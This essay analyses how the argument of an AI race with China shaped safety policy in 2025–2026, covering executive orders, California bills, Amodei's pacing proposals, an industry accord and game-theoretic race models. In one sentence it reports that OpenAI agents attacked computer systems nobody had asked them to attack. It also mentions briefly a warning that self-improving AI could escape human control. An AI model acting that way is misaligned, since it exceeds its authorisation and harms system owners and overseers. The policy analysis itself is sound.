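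The draft order would have required little of the companies. Most of it concerned the government's own defences. Frazier and Rozenshtein list stronger protection for federal networks, more hiring of cybersecurity staff and a Treasury-run clearinghouse where officials and companies would share information about software flaws and fix them. For new AI models, the National Security Agency would use classified tests to set a threshold of hacking ability. A developer could ask whether its model crossed that threshold and could choose to give officials and "trusted partners" access for up to 90 days before release. The drafters expected the objection that this was a disguised licensing scheme, so they added a clause stating that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing or approval.

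The clause did not reassure David Sacks, who called the president on Thursday morning without other officials' knowledge. He reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

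Trump himself gave the race as his reason on the day he postponed the signing, but there were other explanations. One of Axios' sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". Some people in the industry wondered why the Treasury was to lead on software flaws when other agencies had the expertise. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported another possible reason, that several of the invited executives couldn't come.

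The defeat also lasted only twelve days, until the White House released a version of the order on 2 June. The race argument delayed the measure and gave its opponents another chance to influence the text, but did not stop the order.

Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a 90-day review would have delayed companies, and that officials could have abused the power to choose trusted partners. They still supported the draft, partly because the alternative was government access through private channels with no settled rules. They predicted that a White House without an orderly process would overreact in a crisis. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh describes a similar reaction, in which the government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's (Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*).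 If his account is right, the administration balked at voluntary review in May because it might slow American companies, then began stopping their products within weeks.

Some of the people around the president were concerned about both China and safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly among the officials who took the risks seriously and wanted the order signed. A month later he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Days before the cancelled ceremony, more than 60 figures from Trump's movement, led by his former strategist Steve Bannon, had gone further than Bessent by asking Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

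### When the race argument lost

The race argument failed most clearly in the Senate. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, without replacing them with federal law. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that differing state rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

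The margin exaggerates how many senators rejected his reasoning. Even Cruz voted to remove the measure once it was certain to fail. The day before the vote, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had abandoned a compromise with him because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. Republican governors had objected to losing their powers, and state attorneys general from both parties did not want to lose laws they enforced. Most senators decided that these concerns mattered more than the race with China, and few had to decide whether the race was real.

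Supporters of the moratorium then tried another approach. In December 2025 Trump, again citing the race, ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the threat of a lawsuit may discourage legislatures from passing new ones, and there is no way to count any bills it prevents.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, California's second bill on frontier models, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require the audits or shutdown controls that SB 1047 would have. The bill, which Anthropic endorsed, largely followed a report by a group of academics whom Newsom had asked for advice after his veto.

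Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of one AI safety bill and his 2025 signing of another come closest to a controlled comparison in this period. The state and the main companies were the same in both years, and in between, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model good enough to set off record losses in Nvidia's shares. If fear of China had decided the veto, Newsom should have been even less willing to sign in 2025. The biggest change was in the bill, which now mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing. The comparison isn't perfect, because a year of AI progress may also have made the risks look more serious to him.

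### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

The argument returned in a new form in September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies asked for a slowdown. On 8 September Bessent said at an event held by the news site Breitbart that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won the AI race (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI* (2026)). Four days later Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay in which he accepted much of Bessent's fear but drew a different conclusion.

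Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had changed his mind: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders should confirm it, not that development should stop. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

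His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same sort of continuing access that an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
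3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking whether they comply.

Amodei also said that democracies could slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*. If they slowed by more, he warned, Chinese developers could pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

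The condition is stricter than it looks, because any part of the lead that developers use for one model is gone for later ones. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and their Chinese rivals don't slow down. If the Americans spend three months on extra safety work for one model, they have five months left for all later models combined. Amodei wanted a year or two. If the lead is shorter than that, the delay he thinks necessary would violate his own condition, unless China slows too or something else holds it back. That is why he pairs pacing with export controls on chips, and why the third step matters so much to the plan.

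Sam Altman and Musk supported the proposal within a day, and Parekh also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already spoken against slowing down. Leicht and Singer (2026) report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools needed to pace development deliberately.

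Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc 2026, in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 14 September he wrote online that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", mocked Amodei by name and claimed there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China (Chitwood 2026, in *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart*). The next day Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium, which Amodei had not asked for, would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

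Some commentators supported Trump. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought his instincts were right. Others criticised Amodei from the opposite side. Bauschard accepted that America could not just stop while China continued, but objected that Amodei never explained how a better model would lead to military domination, which also requires factories, energy, minerals and trained people. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous, but did not want the industry to police itself, especially under a plan from the leading company.

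Defenders of the race argument could cite Beijing's response to the calls for pacing. China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", and Chinese experts told the state newspaper Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China (Qi 2026, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The experts' claim had some merit, since Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and thinks the United States will have to offer a mutual deal and back it with economic threats. Singer expects Beijing's position to soften if Chinese companies start to see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

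Even a government willing to support a slowdown would have had problems to solve. Leicht points out that companies had not agreed whether to limit a model's abilities, the computing power used for research, or something else. Competitors who agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, which Trump could use to stop them. Singer adds that the methods for checking whether a company has kept its promises are still immature.

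### The summit, the hotline and the accord

Later in September Xi Jinping came to Washington on a state visit, and the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The channel was not wholly new, since Biden and Xi had also discussed AI and their officials had held talks in Geneva. Still, Trump had agreed on a safety measure with China, which he had named two weeks earlier as the only beneficiary of caution. He may have accepted the hotline because it does not slow either country's AI development. Within days he rejected calls for the two countries to work together on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

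On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term he had ordered federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. They agreed that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control:

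- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that it will help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

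The companies also promised to keep their models from breaking into other systems and to meet regularly to set safety standards. The outside evaluators resemble the first step in Amodei's plan. These are real commitments, but the accord created no legal requirements, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The four layers don't limit how fast a company may develop its models, and they don't give the government the early access that the May draft had offered.

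Each side could claim the result. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Huang, who had opposed the slowdown, briefly argued that safety is good business: "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned."

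### Amodei's second essay

In November, Amodei went back to asking for laws. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that Congress require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, which Anthropic had already begun to work with. He also proposed a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, and rules to pace the frontier more generally. He wanted the federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and he did not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. This was only an early outline, but binding rules of this kind would go well beyond the May draft, which had let every developer decline review.

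Amodei's treatment of China had shifted a little. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that he argued America had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China, and that he backed three bills to tighten control over chips. The think tank Forethought had made a similar case in October, reasoning that the United States had about nine times as much computing power for AI as China (Parrack 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). Amodei still rejected a pause by America alone, and said in early December that he would support one only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*).

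Mowshowitz welcomed most of the proposals but saw a deeper problem in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes a leading company with good safety practices will get its competitors to move towards the same standards. But to lead, Anthropic has to build more powerful models quickly, which encourages its competitors to hurry too.

### Sorting out the causes

| Safety measure | Who cited the race against it | Other causes at work | Result |
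|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting duty | Trump, in the replacement order | Party platform, hostility to Biden's policies | Trump ended the duty; voluntary testing continued |
| SB 1047 | Opponents of the bill | Objections to its design, local lobbying | Newsom vetoed it, then signed the narrower SB 53 |
| Safety as the theme of summits and the G7 | France, Germany and Italy in part; NATO | New US administration, support for national companies | Leaders turned to prosperity |
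| Voluntary review of new models | Trump and Sacks | Dislike of regulation, calls from company heads | White House released a version twelve days later |
| State AI laws | Cruz | States' powers, child safety | Senate protected them by 99 to 1 |
| Coordinated slowdown | Trump and Johnson | Dislike of regulation, antitrust law | Companies signed a voluntary accord |

These cases are enough to reject the strongest version of the critics' claim, that politicians drop safety measures whenever someone mentions China. The race argument failed in the Senate and did not stop SB 53. But the events of May suggest that the argument is more than talk. Sacks used it in a private call to the president, where he had no public audience, and Trump repeated it within hours.

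Most of the cases lie between these two. The federal ones are all hard to attribute to the race argument because Trump opposes regulation in general. In January 2025 he told agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for every new one, and most of those rules had nothing to do with a race against China. His administration would probably have weakened AI rules anyway. The race argument may have added something, perhaps by winning over Republicans who distrust the technology companies, but the public record doesn't show how much.

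The federal safety measures that survived (CAISI's agreements, the draft review process and the September accord) were voluntary, while binding rules survived in California. This pattern fits the race argument, since a company can abandon a voluntary measure as soon as a rival catches up, but it fits a simple dislike of regulation equally well.

Public records also omit measures that nobody proposed. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that transparency laws, export controls and better data on jobs were "not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". If advocates ask only for what they think they can get, the race argument could matter most before anyone drafts a bill. Interviews with legislative staff, or successive drafts of the same bill, would be better evidence of this than another list of vetoes.

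### Would the public accept slower AI?

Politicians who invoke the race aren't simply following the voters. Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in spring 2025 for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to promote American competitiveness. Asked to choose between two priorities for the government, 80% wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant fewer rules. The sponsor had no obvious interest in this answer, which makes it more credible. Still, the question combined safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and didn't specify how much slower development would be.

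The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger regulation, has asked about the race more directly. In its July 2023 poll of about 1,000 voters, 72% preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up. In June 2024 it asked a similar number of people to choose between "a careful controlled approach" and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Time magazine reported that three quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach. But the wording favoured this answer, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and a respondent who worried most about China could choose it for that reason.

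Another question in the 2024 poll mentioned China. Half of voters wanted America to use its advantage to prevent any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and strict testing, and 23% wanted it to build such AI as fast as possible to outpace China. Fewer voters chose the cautious option than in the other question, but this option was also much stricter, since "any country" includes America. The drop is therefore not evidence that mentioning China changed anyone's answer. To measure that effect, a pollster would have to ask two random halves of a sample the same question, with China mentioned in only one version.

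Opposition to data centres is easier to measure but is weaker evidence of attitudes to safety. In a poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 61% of Americans, including 54% of Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community (*Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026)). Communities that have fought such projects complain about electricity costs, water and noise, and a resident with those complaints might not object to a faster AI race if the data centres were built elsewhere.

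## How belief in a race changes the effort put into safety

A race narrative can weaken safety even when no politician drops a rule, because developers decide for themselves how long to test a model and whether to hold it back. Outsiders rarely see those decisions, so most research on them is theoretical. Economists and political scientists model a simplified race and work out what rational competitors would do, given their aims and options. These models show which beliefs would lead a company to put less effort into safety, but they can't establish that real companies do so.

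### The leader's safety level

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, an assumption common in race models, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety level 0.5 scores 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.6 and safety level 0.4, which scores 0.2. The winning team then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

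Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, its enmity, is how much worse it considers a rival's success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

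Suppose two teams both know that one of them is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by going below *s* − *D*. Winning at that level is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, since that is the probability that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the probability that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake the leader if *s* is at most *D*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to overtake it, so it chooses *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1, which is the formula in the paper.

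With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.9, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.6, which would give it a higher payoff than the 0.54 it would get from losing. If enmity is 1 and the lead is unchanged, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

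Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know less. If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, while a weak one has to take more risk. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. The table gives the chance of disaster in each case, calculated from the paper's formulas with μ set to 1.

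| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, which surprised the researchers. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from races in which the top two teams are close. When each team knows only its own capability, the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak. Adding teams makes a close finish more likely but a weak winner less likely. So when teams know only their own capabilities, and capability matters much more than skimping on precautions, extra teams can reduce the risk. For example, with μ (the importance of capability relative to skimping)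 at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

These results assume that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. The evolutionary model in *To regulate or not* instead assumes that a developer who skips safety may lose its own gains while its competitors carry on. This fits cases such as a company being sued over its chatbot. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind an AI that escapes its makers' control, and a developer's own caution does not protect it from another developer's AI.

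### What race talk can change

In the formula *D*/*e*, a speech can change a team's belief about the lead (*D*) or its enmity (*e*) without changing any team's true position. Arbel and Tokson report that Vice President Vance has worried that if America paused, Americans could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." That claim is about how bad losing would be, so it raises enmity. Sam Altman's 2017 claim that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" was about the size of the lead. If enmity is 0.4 and a leader that is 0.3 ahead comes to believe it is only 0.1 ahead, it will cut its safety level from 0.75 to 0.25, although its rival has done nothing.

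The effect of enmity also depends on whose enmity changes. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the follower's calculation limits the leader's safety, so the enmity in the formula is really the follower's. If America is ahead and both sides know it, an American speech about the horrors of a Chinese victory doesn't directly affect how much effort America puts into safety. A speech promising American dominance may reduce that effort more, because it gives China more reason to fear losing. When teams know less about each other, each team's own enmity also affects its safety effort.

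The model does not cover enmity above 1, which would mean preferring a disaster to a rival's victory, though some people may feel that way. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in an AI race might reason like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by neglecting its risks. Finishing first is worth *A* and finishing second is worth *B*. A country that stays at the baseline pace while the other accelerates finishes first with probability *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that accelerates alone therefore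 gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.2, so that the gain is 1.8. If *c* is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had been careful. If *c* is 3, they face a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate first, but each will if it expects the other to, since it will then incur *c* anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see the real situation in roughly this second way in *Against racing to AGI*. Countries act on the values they perceive, so a politician who describes AGI as permanent world dominance can turn a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma by making *A* look bigger.

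Claims that AGI is imminent can have a similar effect. In a version of the model with many rounds, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. With *c* at 1, the temptation to accelerate is worth 0.8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country can offset that temptation by earning only about 0.09 more per round from careful development than from rushing. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 0.8 more. So if careful development brings higher returns in the meantime, as the complements argument implies, those returns restrain the race much more when people think AGI is far off.

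### More companies, less safety?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split limited resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. As the number of firms rises, each spends a larger share on speed. The industry's total resources are fixed in the model, so a new firm that brought its own money could have a different effect.

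In the model, once the number of firms passes a critical level, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Like the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it assumes that staying out of the race would not protect anyone from a catastrophe. Wioletta Dziuda explained to her university's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This reasoning may be why some company heads warn about AI while spending billions on it. They could sincerely prefer a slower race but still be unwilling to drop out of the current one.

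The same critical number of firms determines whether giving firms more resources raises or lowers the risk. More resources always make AGI arrive sooner. They can still reduce the risk when there are few firms, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed, but they increase it when there are many. A policy that restricts computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms. In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to support regulation, since a rule that binds everyone lets each firm slow down without falling behind. A single firm can also start a slowdown by making a commitment that its competitors believe, though finding such a commitment is difficult.

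### When rivals hold back

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can wait until they understand a technology better. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker, safer version if it knows enough, or do nothing. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, which the researchers assume is less than 1.

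If two evenly matched states both wait, each will lose half the time, at an expected cost of *e*/2, where *e* is enmity. Deploying a cautious version early might settle the race at once, but it might also cause a disaster. Early deployment is worthwhile only if enmity multiplied by the chance that it ends the race, one way or the other, is more than twice the risk of disaster. With a one-in-eight chance of ending the race and a 1% risk of disaster, both states will wait if enmity is 0.16 or less. They still compete, but neither deploys until the technology is safe, so there is no risk of disaster. This result depends on the technology eventually becoming perfectly safe, which nobody can guarantee for AI.

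*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, explains that at higher levels of enmity, the biggest danger can come from a state that is behind but still capable. Its best chance of winning is to deploy something it doesn't fully understand. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely, so the overall risk would fall. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a smaller gap always makes the leader less safe. The results differ because Stafford and colleagues assume that a state catches up by learning more about the technology, including how to control it.

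Policies that keep a hostile rival slightly behind may be risky, since a rival that is far behind may give up and one that has caught up may be patient. Stafford and colleagues warn against turning this into a general policy of helping or hindering rivals, and think reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never makes a race safer.

They also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions if deploying one carries a risk of disaster above about 20%. If researchers get that risk below 17%, both states always deploy their most powerful versions, and a disaster becomes more likely overall. Further improvements then reduce the total risk. A small improvement in safety therefore isn't always worth having when competitors are already careful.

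Some researchers model when rivals would stop altogether. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

In one model, two firms keep improving a technology until they choose to stop for good, and each improvement might trigger a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the proportional gain in profits from improving the technology further no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster, each firm would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, they never go past that point, because each knows the other will respond. If a firm takes too long to find out that its rival has stopped, both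 may race until a disaster happens.

The two models concern different kinds of information, so this does not necessarily contradict the finding that information makes races more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can learn how capable their rivals are, much as a published test score can show that a competitor is close behind. Fudenberg and Koh instead let firms see whether their rivals have stopped, which is closer to having an inspector confirm that a competitor has halted its training runs. Such confirmation is more reassuring in the model than it would be in reality, because a real company could start again.

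Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival will never stop. If they trust each other too little, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium, even if both are willing to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to the end. A race narrative could do much of its damage by reducing this trust. If Americans believe China will never slow down, they will see no point in stopping first, whether or not that is true. Firms in the model earn more by having better technology than their rival, so they would face pressure to race even if Arbel and Tokson are right that AI competition has no finish line.

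*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models firms that can pause and start again. Two tied firms can both pause while their technology is only slightly beyond what their safety methods can handle, but they race once it is far beyond that. Racing at full speed also remains an equilibrium even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology, so whether firms pause still depends partly on what they expect of each other.

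### How each side's race talk helps the other's accelerationists

The models mostly take beliefs about the rival as given, but one side's words can change the other's beliefs and feed a security dilemma. Such dilemmas are worst when defensive preparations look like offensive ones, a problem the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in 1978. AI is a difficult case because the same data centre can support a hospital or a cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about which is ahead.

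Each country also has people who want to go faster and people who want more safeguards. When an American official announces a race for dominance, Chinese supporters of speed can cite the announcement as proof that being careful is too risky for China. If China then invests more, American supporters of speed can cite the investment, and they will be right that China is speeding up even if the original claim was false. Rendall and colleagues think China could be drawn into a race this way.

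The most direct evidence is still the remark Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai in July 2025, reported by Transformer, about how the American AI Action Plan affected Chinese advocates of guardrails. The remark matches the theory's prediction exactly, but it is one person's impression, relayed secondhand, and it includes no example of a guardrail that China dropped.

Safety was also prominent at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened days after the plan came out. The *Special Edition* on the conference from the newsletter AI Safety in China describes its first plenary session on AI safety. It also reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed China's Politburo in April, warned that AI able to improve itself could escape human control. The organisers had presumably arranged most of this before they saw the American plan, so it isn't good evidence that the plan had no effect.

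Later events don't suggest that Chinese safeguards collapsed either. Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the US and China agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails during Trump's visit in May 2026. In July, Chinese developers still had to pass government safety and content reviews before releasing a model, according to Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026). The effect of belief in a race on the people arguing for stronger safeguards is harder to observe. Wang attributes the lack of open debate about AI in China to state control, so an adviser who lost an argument about safety might never say so in public.

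China also has its own reasons to put AI development first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) mentioned hawkish attitudes in both countries as an obstacle for China's new AI safety association, but also noted that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth through AI. It wrote this in June, before the American plan appeared.

American export controls could reduce safety work at Chinese laboratories without changing anyone's beliefs about a race. Industry observers told Euronews that many Chinese laboratories lacked the computing power for extensive safety training and had concentrated on capability instead. Export controls contribute to that shortage. These laboratories resemble the capable laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues, but a laboratory short of chips might put capability ahead of safety even without a rival.

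Chinese policies can be just as hard for outsiders to interpret. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi Jinping's speech at the 2026 conference, one contributor discussed reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models. It was unclear whether Beijing was worried about alignment or about losing know-how. An American official who expects a race will probably assume it was worried about losing know-how, and miss a possible sign that China is becoming more cautious.

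### Rival companies or rival countries?

Company behaviour offers some evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. Early in 2026 Anthropic narrowed its conditions for delaying a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises such delays "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This resembles the public-information model, in which the leader's safety level falls to zero as its lead disappears, though Anthropic's condition applies only to delays, not to its other precautions.

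The quoted sentence doesn't specify whose lead matters, but American companies' closest competitors are mostly other American companies. Arbel and Tokson observe that the laboratories trade places on the leaderboards every month. With several followers, the leader has to keep its safety level below *D*/*e* for each of them, so the follower with the smallest ratio sets the limit. Suppose an American competitor is 0.05 behind with enmity of 0.3, and a Chinese one is 0.3 behind with enmity of 0.9. The American competitor limits the leader's safety level to about 0.17, while the Chinese one would allow 0.33, so the leader could not raise its safety level even if China dropped out of the race.

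A dispute with the Pentagon at about the same time involved both rivalries. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. In response, the Defense Department cut its use of the models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI stepped in within hours, announcing that it would supply its own models for use on classified networks. It says that it has many of the same worries about safety as Anthropic, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. Anthropic's immediate competitor was American, and no Chinese company could have taken its place. But the head of the Defense Department believes that moving too slowly on military AI is more dangerous than imperfect alignment, so the national race helped create the demand.

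Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had stalled regulation for years. He said the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei's September pacing proposal gives some support to the view that domestic competition matters most, since an agreement among companies in democratic countries would achieve little if China were the only source of pressure. But his condition about the lead over China suggests that he expects rivalry with China to become the main constraint once domestic competition eases.

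Rivalry between companies explains day-to-day decisions about testing and release better than the race with China does, though the evidence is still thin. Records of how long each company tested its models would be better evidence, because they would show whether companies shortened tests when an American competitor was about to release a model or when a Chinese one was. The race with China may matter more in debates over regulation. A law requiring every American developer to run the same tests would stop them from gaining on one another by testing less, but opponents can argue that it would help China. That argument can therefore prolong a competition between American companies in which China plays little part.

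## What safety rules cost in money and time

The race argument starts from the claim that safety rules slow the developers who have to obey them. Four different costs could do the slowing:

- the money a company spends on testing and staff
- the computing power it uses for tests instead of training
- the delay before it can release a model
- uncertainty about what the law requires, or will require next year

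Safety rules differ in how much they add to a company's expenses and how long they delay its work. A company that has to publish a safety plan must pay lawyers for some of their time but doesn't have to wait, while a 90-day government review adds little to the wage bill but could use up much of the company's lead. People who argue about the burden of regulation often have different kinds of burden in mind, as two bloggers did in an exchange that began in November 2025.

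### Alexander's one or two per cent

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of safety rules in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked mainly at California's SB 53 and a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act. He took such bills to require disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, and tests of whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help create biological weapons.

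To price the tests, he looked at METR and Apollo Research, which already ran similar ones, and estimated their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. Big companies pay more than nonprofits, so he assumed OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. At the lower figure, testing would add 0.1% to the training cost.

Alexander then asked some people who worked at AI companies whether this estimate seemed right. They said most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a total ten times higher, or 1% of the training cost. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected safety advocates to ask for next.

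Alexander put America's computing power at ten times China's and equated that advantage with a lead of one to two years. If safety rules add 2% to the cost of training, a company that could have trained a model ten times bigger than China's best can still train one about 9.8 times bigger. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time to the lead, losing 2% shortens the lead by three to six days.

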